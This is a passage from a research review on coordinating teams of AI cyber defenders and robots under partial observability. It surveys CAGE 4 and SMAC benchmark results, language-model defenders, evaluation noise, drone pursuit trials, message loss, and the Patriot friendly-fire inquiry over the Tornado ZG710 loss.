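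Defenders might also gain less than attackers from asking questions. An attacker that has discovered a machine keeps that knowledge, and a teammate can use it many steps later. A defender's alerts are often false, and even a correct one can soon be out of date.

### What knowledge of the true state is worth

Complete views contain only what the attackers have discovered, not the full state. To measure directly how much hidden information reduces defenders' performance, researchers would have to train CAGE 4 defenders that see the full state during play. No such experiment appears to have been published. The closest evidence comes from Rice and colleagues, who wrote simple rules that use the simulator's true state.

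Rice and colleagues tested a rule for supervising a trained team of defenders. When an attacker held a machine, the rule could trigger an order for the responsible defender to restore it, but only once that defender was free and at least 32 steps had passed since its last such order. They tested the rule against the standard attacker and a harsher one, which gains control faster and spends more of its time disrupting services. Each result is an average over 100 episodes.

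| Team | Attacker | Score without the rule | Points gained with the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| KEEP | Standard | −187.32 | 12.5 |
| H-MARL Expert | Standard | −136.43 | 3.3 |
| KEEP | Harsher | −1,115.65 | 624.9 |
| H-MARL Expert | Harsher | −842.76 | 414.8 |

Against the standard attacker, the gain for KEEP is barely distinguishable from zero (95% confidence interval 0.1 to 25.7), and the gain for H-MARL Expert is not distinguishable from zero. One reason is that the team loses a point for every restoration. Without those penalties, the gains would have been 37.5 points for KEEP and 28.7 for H-MARL Expert. Against the harsher attacker, knowing the true state cut KEEP's losses by more than half.

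Rice and colleagues also tested a defence that used only hand-written rules and had access to the true state. Its score against the harsher attacker, calculated from the figures they report, was about −275, so it lost only a quarter as many points as KEEP.

Hidden information does not explain this whole difference, because neither trained team had prepared for the harsher attacker. But a team trained with the full state might do better than these rules, which rely heavily on restoring machines.

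Messages could supply only part of the information the rules used. In a set of KEEP's episodes against the standard attacker, Rice and colleagues kept each alert on record until a defender dealt with the machine. At any given time, the record covered about 52% of the machines the attacker held, and only 28.5% of the machines on it were compromised. Even if all five defenders pooled their alerts, they would have no current alert for about half of the compromised machines. Better detection within each zone might therefore help a CAGE 4 team more than a larger message channel would.

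### Language models as defenders

Castro and colleagues used large language models to control CAGE 4 defenders. They also designed a message format that both language models and trained policies such as KEEP could use.

| Bits | Meaning |
|---|---|
| 1 to 5 | One bit per defender, set to 1 if the sender has seen malicious activity coming from that defender's area |
| 6 and 7 | Worst problem in the sender's own area: 00 for none, 01 for a scan or remote exploit, 10 for user-level access, 11 for full control |
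| 8 | 1 if the sender is still busy with an action |

Suppose the defender of Restricted Zone A is first on the list. If the defender of Operational Zone A detects a scan from Restricted Zone A and is free to act, it broadcasts 10000 01 0. The message shows which zone the attack came from and how far it has got, but not which machine is affected.

The language model received a description of its role and the possible actions, with examples of valid answers. At each step it also received the current observation, including its last action and whether that had succeeded. It had no other record of earlier steps, so it was close to a reactive policy.

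A team of five defenders run by GPT-4o-mini scored −2,547 on average against several kinds of attacker, while the retrained KEEP team scored −493. Against an attacker that concentrated on critical services, the language-model team did worse than no defence. The researchers had left the scoring rules out of the instructions to see how the model would handle a realistic incident. The model avoided restoring machines, possibly because its instructions included a warning that this would disrupt users.

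Castro and colleagues also tested mixed teams in which a language model guarded headquarters and KEEP guarded the other four zones. The best results came from o3-mini, the slowest model. With only two episodes per condition, the ranking of the models is unreliable, but the gap of about 2,000 points between the all-KEEP and all-GPT-4o-mini teams is much too large to be chance. All the models date from 2024 or early 2025, so the scores are a poor guide to what current models could do.

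The team of language models took 4,704.6 seconds per experiment, about 104 times as long as the trained policies. Each experiment had two episodes of 500 steps with five defenders, so each decision took just under a second on average. This is slow for a simulator but might be fast enough in practice, since Rice and colleagues note that real intrusions spread between machines over minutes.

The messages affected the language models' actions. The model in the mixed team removed processes or blocked traffic when teammates reported a possible compromise, and often chose milder actions if the attacker had only user-level access. It sometimes misread the messages, for example by attributing defender 3's report to defender 4. Castro and colleagues did not test the same team without messages, so their results do not show whether communication improved its defence.

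The newer perimeter simulations by Ullah and colleagues do include such a comparison. In these simulations, an auction with fixed rules settles conflicts over tasks, so a language model has fewer chances to misread a teammate's report.

Neither experiment tests whether a group of language models can pool facts held by different members. A controlled test would give each member a different part of the evidence, so that only the group could solve the problem. It would compare the group with one model that has all the evidence, and with a group that can't communicate. The gates example has the right structure for this test. If two language models talked to each other and still stopped only 2/3 of random attacks, they would have gained nothing from their messages.

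## Whether the simulations test what they claim to test

The small gains from messages in CAGE 4 could mean that messages do little for defenders, or that the simulation doesn't require the information they carry. A team can sometimes succeed without working out the hidden part of the state. Suppose attacks at the three gates always came in the order A, B, C. Each defender would still see only one gate, but the pair could win every time by counting attacks. Messages would then bring no benefit, but that result would not carry over to the original problem.

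### Winning battles without looking

The StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge (SMAC) became perhaps the most popular test for teams that train centrally and then act on local histories. Each agent controls one unit in a small battle against the game's built-in program and sees only what is within a fixed range. In *SMACv2*, Ellis, Cook and colleagues (2022) trained agents that received only the current step number and their own identity. Such an "open-loop" policy plays a memorised sequence of actions, whatever the enemy does.

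On several maps, the open-loop teams won as often as teams with normal observations. Across the two learning algorithms that Ellis and colleagues tried, the open-loop teams failed completely on only four maps. Every battle on a map began with the same units in the same places, and little happened at random afterwards, so the same actions led to nearly the same battle each time.

Each agent in SMAC also saw most of what it needed, because agents could see farther than they could shoot and the two sides started close together. Ellis and colleagues call partial observability "meaningful" if one agent sees something that matters for what a teammate should do, and the teammate neither knows it nor can infer it. The three gates meet this condition.

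This affects how to read Hu and colleagues' StarCraft experiments with lost messages. Their teams lost the largest share of their wins with six agents in a corridor and with five agents against six, which are two of the four maps that open-loop policies couldn't solve. On maps that open-loop policies can solve, a team may be able to fall back on a memorised sequence of actions when messages fail, so a small drop in wins there is weak evidence that the team copes well with missing information.

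The redesigned benchmark, SMACv2, randomizes the units and their starting positions for each battle and gives each type of unit its true range. Open-loop policies did not learn to play any of the new maps well. Random starts make agents rely on their observations, but they don't ensure that teammates see different things. Ellis and colleagues therefore added a separate challenge in which the first agent to spot an enemy can always see it within range, while each teammate can see that enemy only with probability p. Teams came close to solving the task in several cases at p = 1, but struggled to reach even modest win rates at p = 0.

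At first, agents could get the hidden information another way, from the list of permitted actions that SMAC normally gives each of them. The list includes attacking an enemy only if that enemy is within range. While agents had this list, hiding enemies from them made little difference. Ellis and colleagues removed the list because they thought the agents simply favoured attacking and relied on it to rule out impossible targets.

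### Teammates who make themselves predictable

Agents can also ignore their observations when their teammates, rather than the environment, are predictable. *Remembering the Markov Property in Cooperative MARL* (Tessera, Hinckeldey and colleagues, 2025) shows this with a four-agent game. Each agent sees only the previous actions of its two neighbours. At each step, it chooses an action and predicts what the other three will choose, and the team earns a reward for correct predictions.

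Agents with memory scored 9.97 and reactive agents 9.59, both close to the maximum. Agents that observed nothing still scored about 9. They had settled on fixed action patterns during training, so they could predict one another without observations.

When the researchers replaced two of the four agents with simple programs that followed their own patterns, every kind of team dropped to between 4.0 and 4.8. Observations didn't help because the agents had never learned to use them. The researchers then trained new agents with the same kind of network alongside two such programs, each starting at a random point in its cycle, which made observations necessary. Agents with memory learned to recognise the cycles, reactive agents did worse, and agents without observations failed.

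For a defence team, such a convention is a form of agreement before play, and it works as long as the agents that train together are deployed together. It becomes a weakness when an operator replaces one defender with a newer version or an attacker takes control of one. A test cannot reveal this weakness if all the defenders come from the same training run.

### Probing 37 scenarios

Tessera, Hinckeldey and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Dec-POMDP Reasoning in Cooperative MARL*, looked for these shortcuts in 37 common training scenarios. They trained policies with and without memory, each from ten random seeds, using one algorithm with independent critics and another with a centralised critic. They used only independent critics in the five scenarios where every agent sees the full state.

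Their first measure is the memory gap, the difference between the average returns J of the two kinds of policy:

Δ = J(policy with memory) − J(reactive policy)

Each comparison used two runs with the same seed, scenario and algorithm. A scenario counted as benefiting from memory if the gap between paired runs was reliably above zero and the agents' actions depended on their histories as well as on their current observations.

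The second measure, private information flow, is about teammates. It asks how much better an observer who already knows agent j's history could predict j's next action after also learning agent i's history:

PIF(i→j) = H(aⱼ | hⱼ) − H(aⱼ | hⱼ, hᵢ)

H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. If j's history leaves two equally likely actions and i's history determines which one j will take, the flow is one bit. Tessera and colleagues divide the flow by the first term, which gives the share of the uncertainty that i's history removes.

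| Scenarios | Task | Memory improved returns | Teammate's information helped predict actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| MPE | Simple movement and signalling | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| SMAX, original maps | StarCraft-style battles with fixed teams | 9 of 9 | 6 of 9 |
| SMAX, SMACv2-style maps | The same with random teams and positions | 3 of 3 | 2 of 3 |
| MaBrax | Each agent moves part of one robot's body | 1 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
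| Hanabi | Card game in which players see only the others' cards | 0 of 1 | 0 of 1 |
| Overcooked V1 | Cooking in a kitchen that everyone sees in full | 0 of 5 | 1 of 5 |
| Overcooked V2 | Cooking with information hidden from some players | 0 of 11 | 9 of 11 |
| All | | 16 of 37 | 26 of 37 |

Policies used their histories to some extent in all 37 scenarios, but in more than half of them this did not improve returns. The need for both memory and teammates' information is clearest in an MPE task where one agent sees the goal but cannot move, and the other can move but must learn the goal from short messages. Memory improved returns more in this task than in the other two MPE tasks. The firewall agent that Popa and colleagues added to a simulated network depended on its teammates in the same way.

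### What the two measures can miss

The count of 16 somewhat understates the value of memory. In the five Overcooked V1 kitchens, every agent sees the full state, so memory has little to add. Excluding those kitchens, memory helped in half of the scenarios. A network with memory is also harder to train. In one of the five kitchens, memory made results worse, with a typical gap of −220. A network can ignore its memory, so training difficulty alone must have caused that loss. The same difficulty could cancel out a real benefit in other scenarios.

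Memory can also help by letting a network count steps, which is unrelated to hidden information. Among the nine original maps in SMAX, a reimplementation of SMAC, the memory gap was largest on two with mixed teams of five and eight units. Ellis and colleagues had found that on the SMAC versions of these maps, a policy given only the step number did as well as one with full observations. Part of the gap in SMAX may therefore come from counting steps. To rule this out, a comparison would have to give the reactive policy the step number too.

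Private information flow is harder to interpret. With complete histories and exact calculations, it would always be zero, because agent j chooses its action using only its own history, hⱼ, and its own random numbers, so agent i's history cannot improve a prediction made from hⱼ. This is true even at the three gates, where each defender needs to know what the other sees. The measured values can be positive because Tessera and colleagues have to summarise the histories and estimate the uncertainty from limited samples. A positive value is a sign that i's view contains something relevant to j's action that the estimate from j's own data missed.

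This may be why Hanabi failed the test, although its players depend on clues about cards that only others can see. A clue becomes part of the receiver's own observation, so the giver's view adds nothing to the prediction. The test is also lenient, because a scenario passed if the value for any agent, under any type of training tried, was above the average for the same data with the actions shuffled. The 11 failures therefore don't prove that private information is unimportant, and the 26 passes are weak evidence that it is important.

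The Overcooked results suggest that the measure can detect unequal views. Overcooked's designers introduced hidden information in the second version, and the share of layouts that passed rose from 20% to 82%. Surprisingly, 67% of both the original and the SMACv2-style maps passed in SMAX. Tessera and colleagues suggest that several original maps already had meaningful information flow between agents. The SMACv2-style maps also differ from the originals mainly in having random teams and starting positions, because Ellis and colleagues had put the rule that hides enemies from teammates into a separate challenge. There were only three SMACv2-style maps, so a different result on one of them would have changed their pass rate by 33 percentage points.

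Tessera and colleagues stress that their measures describe trained policies, so stronger or weaker algorithms might give different results for the same task. If the defenders at the gates had learned always to go to C, for example, the measures would show no teamwork under partial observability, although better use of their views would double their wins. Only a strong result can show what a task requires. If a reactive policy achieves the best possible score, the task doesn't require memory, but two mediocre policies with equal scores don't show whether it does.

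### How much CAGE 4 requires of its defenders

Tessera and colleagues did not test CAGE 4. The closest result to a memory gap there comes from Rigoni and colleagues, whose teams did slightly worse with memory. They suggest that their implementation of memory may explain this. Because their teams were weaker than the best entries, this is one of the cases that leave the question open.

The evidence about teammates' information is better. *Hierarchical Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning for Cyber Network Defense* (2024), the paper that introduced H-MARL, reports that each attacker in CAGE 4 scans mostly within its own zones and rarely reaches into others. A defender can therefore concentrate on its own zone and needs little communication. An early warning would be most useful when an intrusion crosses from one defender's zone into another's, but such intrusions are uncommon. In a case study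 with a new attacker, eight-bit warnings about possibly compromised machines helped somewhat.

Some information in these simulators is also hidden by accident. *CybORG++* (2024) describes errors in the simulator for CAGE 2, the earlier challenge with a single defender. Some of the defender's actions did not work as intended, and only certain attacks reliably affected its reward. In some cases its observations also failed to show that an attacker had broken into a machine, so a defender that learned to cope with the missing information was partly learning to work around a bug.

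### Orders that disappear

CAGE 4 has a similar problem, because the simulator discards orders to busy agents and the documented observation doesn't show whether an agent is busy. Rice and colleagues found in their audit that the team still loses one point if the discarded order was to restore a machine, a penalty that the challenge's published reward tables don't list.

KEEP and H-MARL Expert avoid the problem because their software reads the busy signal directly from the simulator. This gives them slightly more information than the challenge's documentation says a defender has. Rice and colleagues measured the value of this information by switching off the busy-signal check in the finished teams and running 100 episodes with each.

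| Team | Score with the check | Score without it | Points lost | Discarded restore orders per episode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KEEP | −187.32 | −286.90 | 99.58 | 102.58 |
| H-MARL Expert | −136.43 | −282.41 | 145.98 | 145.98 |

For KEEP, the extra charges account for the whole loss, leaving a difference indistinguishable from zero. For H-MARL Expert, they account for the loss exactly. Its agents carried out the same actions at every step of all 100 episodes with and without the check, so the network was equally well defended, but the scores differ by 146 points. Without their checks, the two teams would be 4.49 points apart instead of 50.89.

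Discarded orders can also distort conclusions about outside help. Rice and colleagues first let a supervising rule with access to the true state send orders at any time. Against the harsher attacker, it recovered 48.7% of the additional losses for KEEP but only 14.0% for H-MARL Expert, which made H-MARL Expert seem much harder to supervise. However, H-MARL Expert's agents were busy more often, and only 35.8% of the orders they received took effect, compared with 60.5% for KEEP. When the rule sent orders to agents only once they were free, it recovered 67.3% for KEEP and 58.7% for H-MARL Expert.

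A warning from a teammate could fail in the same way. If it prompts a busy defender to order a restoration immediately, the order has no effect and incurs a one-point penalty, even if the warning was accurate. The language-model defenders of Castro and colleagues were at risk of this because their instructions gave them no option to wait. Rice and colleagues point to a group of 101 out of 499 logged decisions whose common theme was that the model ordered an analysis while a decoy was still in progress.

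Teams with similar scores can behave differently. In the H-MARL paper's tests, a standard learned team scored −180 and H-MARL with a learned rule for choosing subtasks scored −181.62. The standard team wasted about 28 recovery actions per episode on clean machines, while the H-MARL team wasted fewer than four. If messages changed a team's score, researchers would need to count these actions to tell whether the network had become safer or the team had only made fewer unnecessary recoveries.

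### The same team with different scores

KEEP's neural network gives each action a probability, and the agent then draws one at random. The challenge's evaluation script fixes the random numbers for the simulated network and its attackers but not for these draws. Rice and colleagues ran the same policy repeatedly on the same 100 simulated networks and found that 88.9% of the variance in the outcome of an episode came from the policy's own draws (95% interval 71.6% to 99.8%). The average scores of two identical copies of KEEP differed by up to 14.9 points, more than the 4.65 points between the top two entries in the competition.

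Randomness in choosing actions seems to help KEEP. When it always took its most probable action, its score fell from −187.32 to −552.22. This may be because random choices stop an agent from repeating an ineffective action, but the experiment doesn't establish the cause.

Training adds more variation. Rice and colleagues trained KEEP from scratch with three different seeds, after repairing faults in its training program. After 2,000 updates, the three teams scored −316.72, −218.71 and −189.97. The released version scores about −191, so one team matched it and two fell short. Rice and colleagues also compared four pairs of runs with and without the training program's check for busy agents. In all four, the teams trained without the check were ahead after 100 updates but behind from 200 to 400, when the comparison ended.

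### How large a gain from messages must be

These figures allow an estimate of the smallest gain from messages that an experiment in CAGE 4 could detect. For KEEP, an average over 100 episodes has a standard error of about 6.3 points. If scores vary equally with and without messages, the difference between the two teams' averages has a standard error of about 8.9 points (√2 × 6.3) and a 95% margin of error of about 17 points. Testing both teams on the same 100 networks reduces the margin only to about 16 points, because differences between networks cause little of the variation. Reducing it to 5 points would take about 1,200 episodes per team.

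That margin applies to two finished teams. To learn whether messages help in general, researchers must train several teams with messages and several without, which makes the variation between training runs more important. The three retrained versions of KEEP have a standard deviation of about 66 points. With five training runs per condition, as in the experiments of Rigoni and colleagues, that spread would give a margin of error of nearly 100 points. Three runs are too few to estimate the spread well, and a different algorithm may vary less. Even so, the lack of a significant benefit in those experiments does not rule out a gain of 50 points, which is about the difference between KEEP and H-MARL Expert. Similarly, a 20-point gain based on one training run with messages and one without would not show that messages help.

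The standard attacker also leaves little room for improvement. Even the supervising rule raised KEEP's score against it by only 12.5 points. If messages help by a similar amount, the benefit is smaller than the margin of error for 100 episodes.

The harsher attacker would make a much better test. Scores against it vary more, with a standard error of 32.4 points over 100 episodes, so the margin of error for comparing two teams rises to about 90 points. But the same rule gained 624.9 points against this attacker, about seven times that margin. If messages provided even a quarter of that benefit, the gain would clearly exceed the evaluation noise, though researchers would still have to repeat the training enough times to show that it did not come from one lucky run.

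## What robot trials and fielded defences show

Even a well-designed experiment in CAGE 4 depends on the simulator's assumptions about what a defender sees and when. Physical robots, real software and accident inquiries can expose failures that nobody built into a simulator. But such cases are few, and researchers rarely repeat one with the full state available, so it is hard to measure how much the missing information harmed the defence.

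### Where robots get their positions

In many laboratory trials, cameras around the room track every robot, and the team acts on those positions instead of its own sensor readings. *Multi-Robot Open Adaptive Teaming Across Unseen Environments, Partners, and Scales* (2026) describes trials of cooperative pursuit with small drones and four-legged robots. Twelve cameras tracked the drones in a 3.6 by 5 metre arena. For the four-legged robots, fifty cameras covered a 6 by 8 metre arena and sent every robot's position and orientation to the program that planned the pursuit. Such trials test whether a policy can control real machines, but they are weak evidence that it works under partial observability.

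Silveria, Marques de Araujo and colleagues (2026), in *Decentralized UAV Swarms for Ground Target Protection in GPS- and Communication-Denied Environments*, removed the messages. Three small drones circled a moving ground vehicle to protect it from a fourth drone. Each defender adjusted its turning rate ω using only the angle a to the drone ahead of it on the circle and the angle b to the drone behind:

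ω = ω₀ + k · (1/b − 1/a)

Here ω₀ is the normal turning rate and k sets how strongly the defender reacts. The defender speeds up if the drone behind gets too close, because 1/b grows, and slows down if the drone ahead is too close. The spacing is stable when all the gaps are equal, at 120 degrees for three drones.

When the attacker came within 3.5 metres, the defenders left the vehicle and surrounded the attacker instead. Once the attacker was within 1 metre of the vehicle, the defenders closed in on the attacker and landed just before a collision to avoid damage. They exchanged no messages during the sequence.

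However, the drones were unevenly spaced as they circled the vehicle, with gaps between them ranging from 60 to 180 degrees. A drone's estimate of a gap was sometimes wrong by more than 20 degrees. Each drone assumed its teammates were turning at the same rate as it was, but each set its rate from its own estimate of the vehicle's speed, so the assumption failed when those estimates differed.

The drones were too small to carry the necessary sensors, so an external tracking system supplied the relative positions. Silveria and colleagues added random errors to imitate a real sensor and assumed that nothing blocked a drone's view. As a result, although the defenders exchanged no messages, they always knew roughly where everyone was, much like those in Vijay and colleagues' perimeter simulations. Silveria and colleagues do not give a success rate over repeated flights.

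*Decentralized End-to-End Multi-AAV Pursuit* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports outdoor flights in which two drones pursued a third among obstacles without external tracking. The pursuers used onboard laser scanners and computers, and sent each other their positions and velocities by radio.

In simulation, the pair caught an evader twice as fast as themselves in at least 95% of runs. With nine obstacles, a rival method that knew the obstacles' exact positions succeeded in 98% of runs, compared with 95% for the pair, but took longer to catch the evader. This is one of the few comparisons with a better-informed team, but the two methods also used different neural networks, so the difference in results may not come from the information alone.

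In the outdoor flights, the pursuers did not have to detect the evader, which is an important part of the sensing problem. They took its position from the localisation estimates that the drones shared, and a real intruder would not share its own. Li and colleagues report successful encirclement outdoors but give no success rate to compare with the 95% in simulation.

In *Cooperative Circumnavigation for Multi-Quadrotor Systems via Onboard Sensing* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025), three drones had to keep a ground robot encircled, using their own cameras to find it. Each drone measured its distance to its teammates by radio. Because a distance alone does not give a direction, the drones also told one another how far they had just moved, and each combined the distances and movements to work out where its teammates were. When an obstacle blocked a drone's view of the ground robot, the drone used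 its neighbours' measurements instead.

| Trial | Task | How defenders located teammates | How defenders located the target | Messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Silveria and colleagues | Three drones protect a vehicle from one drone | External tracking with added errors | External tracking with added errors | None |
| Li and colleagues | Two drones pursue one | Positions sent by radio | Shared localisation estimates | Yes |
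| Liu and colleagues | Three drones encircle a ground robot | Radio distances and reported movements | Own cameras, or a neighbour's when blocked | Yes |

Each of the three teams relied on external tracking, messages or both. In Liu and colleagues' system, a drone that loses its links also loses track of its teammates, which cannot happen in Ullah and colleagues' simulations.

Pooling views can also help locate an intruder. *Vision-based Perimeter Defense via Multiview Pose Estimation* (2022) estimates intruders' positions from the defenders' cameras instead of treating those positions as known, and reports that combining several defenders' views improved the defence.

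### Lost messages and jamming

*Lightweight Decentralized Neural Network-Based Strategies for Multi-Robot Patrolling* (2024) measures how patrols get worse as more messages are lost, from perfect communication to none, though not in a field test. It measures performance by idleness, the time that places go without a visit. The table gives average idleness relative to the same team with perfect communication, as a range over three patrol strategies.

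| Messages lost | Two robots | Four robots |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 1.03–1.05 | 1.05–1.06 |
| 50% | 1.05–1.09 | 1.13–1.14 |
| 75% | 1.10–1.15 | 1.26–1.28 |
| 90% | 1.17–1.23 | 1.47–1.50 |
| 100% | 1.25–1.29 | 1.68–1.71 |

Larger teams depended more on messages. With half the messages lost, idleness rose by at most 9% for two robots but by 22% to 26% for eight. For four robots, delivering even one message in ten avoided almost a third of the increase in idleness that occurred when no messages arrived.

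Jamming is a harder test than random message loss, and defenders may cause it themselves. Silveria and colleagues note that jammers are a common defence against hostile drones but also interfere with other devices. Their own drones exchange no messages, so jamming would not disrupt their coordination, though the trial did not include a jammer. Li and colleagues expect filtering and prediction to compensate for poor links, but they report no flights with degraded communication. To measure the effect of jamming, researchers would need to fly the same team with and without it, then repeat the flights using positions from an external tracking system.

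### The loss of Tornado ZG710

A missing communications link in air defence contributed to deaths during the 2003 Iraq war. The US Army's Patriot surface-to-air missile system shot down two friendly aircraft. On 22 March a Patriot battery destroyed the Royal Air Force Tornado ZG710 over Kuwait, killing its crew of two. On 2 April Patriot missiles hit a US Navy F/A-18C and killed its pilot (The Register, 2004).

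Human crews operated the batteries, so these were not failures of fully autonomous defenders. But each battery had to act on a limited view of the airspace, and its software classified what the radar detected.

The UK Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the findings of the Royal Air Force's Board of Inquiry. The engagement went as follows:

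1. The Tornado began its descent towards its base. Its flight path now matched the computer's criteria for an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that attacks radars.
2. The crew's display showed such a missile coming straight at the battery.
3. The battery sent an identification friend or foe (IFF) signal, which a friendly aircraft should answer automatically. It received no reply.
4. The crew had about one minute to decide, and fired in self-defence. This complied with the rules of engagement.

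The battery's own communications equipment was still on its way from the United States. It could contact battalion headquarters and other units only by radio through a neighbouring battery, which had voice and data links to headquarters. The crew therefore could not see what was happening in the wider airspace.

The software treated the missing IFF reply as evidence of an enemy, but silence can also mean that a friend's equipment has failed. The Board concluded that the Tornado's IFF had a fault its crew did not know about, most likely a power failure that triggered no cockpit warning. Defenders at the gates run the same risk of misreading silence if they report only attacks.

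The Board named eight contributory factors:

| Factor | What the Board found |
|---|---|
| Classification criteria | They covered missiles from around the world, not just the known Iraqi threat |
| Rules of engagement | They did not do enough to protect a misclassified friendly aircraft |
| Firing doctrine and training | Crews learned to react quickly and trust the system, with little focus on false alarms |
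| Autonomous operation | Without its communications equipment, the battery lacked the wider picture |
| The battery's IFF procedures | The battery had no codes for Mode 1, an unencrypted form of IFF that all coalition aircraft used |
| The Tornado's IFF | It had a fault unknown to the crew |
| Routes and airspace control | The return procedures did not account for the batteries' positions and fields of fire |
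| Orders and instructions | Guidance on flying without IFF was misleading |

The missing links may have contributed to more than one of these factors, since the Board thought they might have made it harder for the battery to obtain the Mode 1 codes. The Board was more certain about other causes, concluding that an encrypted IFF reply (Mode 4) would have prevented the engagement. If the crew had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. A wider picture would only have made the crew more likely to recognise a friendly aircraft.

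A task force of the US Defense Science Board (2005) studied Patriot's performance across the whole war. Its full report is classified, and its public summary acknowledges that there was often too little data to establish exact causes. The task force identified three shortfalls:

- Mode 4 IFF performed very poorly, as it had in many training exercises.
- Patriot and other major air defence systems did not share a common picture. They lacked the communication links, and also the ability to recognise when different sensors were tracking the same aircraft.
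- Patriot's operating protocol was largely automatic, and operators had learned to trust the software. This suited heavy missile attacks but not a sky full of friendly aircraft.

The task force said a Patriot battery could be "very much alone". Better radio links would not have fixed this by themselves, because a battery can use a report about a friendly aircraft only if it can match the report to the right track on its own radar.

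The task force nevertheless judged Patriot's missile defence a substantial success. Batteries engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they defended. Eight of the engagements succeeded and the ninth probably did. Batteries could apparently see enough to stop these missiles, but not enough to tell friend from foe reliably.

Friendly aircraft were also far more common than enemy missiles. The coalition flew about 41,000 sorties, so the two shootdowns amount to roughly one per 20,000 sorties. But Patriot had so few real missiles to engage that the two shootdowns made up 18% of its engagements, according to the U.S. Army Research Laboratory. A classifier that rarely misidentifies an aircraft can therefore still be wrong about a large share of the targets it selects.

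The proposed remedies addressed both operators and communication links. An Army briefing described in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003) called for more emphasis on voice and data communication. It also warned that Patriot operators had lost some of the skills needed to keep track of all aircraft because their training had focused on ballistic missiles. The Defense Science Board task force recommended more operator control. It also expected links to other systems to give crews of MEADS, the planned successor to Patriot, a much better picture of the airspace, but it based this on the planned design, not on a test.

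### Trained defenders on real software

For networks, the step between a simulator and live use is emulation, in which virtual machines run real operating systems and services. Researchers often cite a 66% success rate for agents moved from simulation to emulation. *FOE-Dreamer* (Du and Kiekintveld, 2026) uses it to illustrate how hard this move is for defenders, but the figure comes from tests of attackers in *CybORG* (Standen, Lucas and colleagues, 2021).

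Standen and colleagues trained 21 attackers in simulation and ran each one ten times on a small emulated network. The attackers succeeded in 139 of 210 runs. Almost half succeeded every time, and four never did. In one failed run, the attacker did not route its attack around a firewall, probably because it had learned to rely on a detail that appeared only in the simulator's observations.

*A Cyber Range Evaluation of Inductive Autonomous Network Incident Response Agents* (Nyberg, Sommestad and colleagues, 2026) tested defenders on a network of 37 virtual machines. A single defender protected the whole network for two hours against an automated attacker. Every 30 seconds, it could receive new alerts and then shut down a machine or cut that machine's traffic with other parts of the network. Two of the defenders had trained in a simulator, one with perfect alerts and the other with 1% false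 alerts and 1% missed ones.

In the emulated network, simulated staff sent emails, opened files and used remote desktops, and these activities set off false alerts. At each step, a machine had an average 3.3% chance of a false alert for each type of attack step, compared with 1.7% without staff. The table shows results with staff present, and each figure is an average that combines the damage from the attack with the disruption the defender caused. The "guided" attacker took the fastest route to one target, while the "exploratory" attacker roamed more widely.

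| Defender | Cost against guided attacker | Cost against exploratory attacker |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2,883 | 10,875 |
| Fixed rule that responds to every alert | 9,525 | 12,157 |
| Trained with perfect alerts | 13,205 | 14,270 |
| Trained with some wrong alerts | 5,812 | 8,597 |
| Human operators | 2,956 | 2,875 |

The defender trained with perfect alerts did worse than no defence. Against the guided attacker, its own countermeasures accounted for 11,770 of its total penalty of 13,205. Training with even a few wrong alerts cut the total by more than half, although the real false-alert rate was over three times as high as in training. This supports training defenders on observations with the kinds of errors they will encounter in use.

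The human operators were much better at ignoring false alerts, but there were only five of them. They could also examine the logs directly, while the trained defenders received a simplified version, which may explain part of their advantage. Against the guided attacker, even the human operators did no better than leaving the network undefended, because the attacker reached few valuable machines and defensive measures carried large penalties.

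Defenders usually train in simulators because real networks are slow. Nyberg and colleagues trained theirs for two million simulated steps, which would take almost two years at 30 seconds per step. *The MAL Simulator* (2026) describes the simulator they used and notes that there is little precedent for evaluating such agents in an emulated network. Nyberg and colleagues found earlier studies that trained and tested defenders in more realistic networks, but report that all of them used fewer than ten machines.

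Du and Kiekintveld trained a defender directly on an emulated network of eight machines rather than in a simulator. The defender learned a model of how the network behaves, then practised mostly on situations that the model generated. It also learned to separate the effects of ordinary users from those of the attacker, and to infer which type of attacker it faced. After three days of training, its losses were about half those of two standard learning methods given the same amount of computation. The network had no real users or attackers, and its two types of attacker followed fixed scripts, although the researchers call it an "operational network".

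All these defenders worked alone, so the tests don't show whether messages would help a team on real software. *ARENA* (2026) points out that the same attack produces different records on Linux containers, Windows machines and hybrid cloud systems, so a defender that succeeds on one emulated network may not recognise the attack on another.

Rice and colleagues knew of no defender trained by reinforcement learning that was in production use, and Nyberg and colleagues consider their own approach still far from practical for a real organisation, mainly because it is sensitive to false alerts. Language-model agents may be closer to routine use. *ARENA* describes them as moving into security operations centres to investigate and contain attacks with little human intervention, but this description of a trend does not show how well such agents defend a live network.
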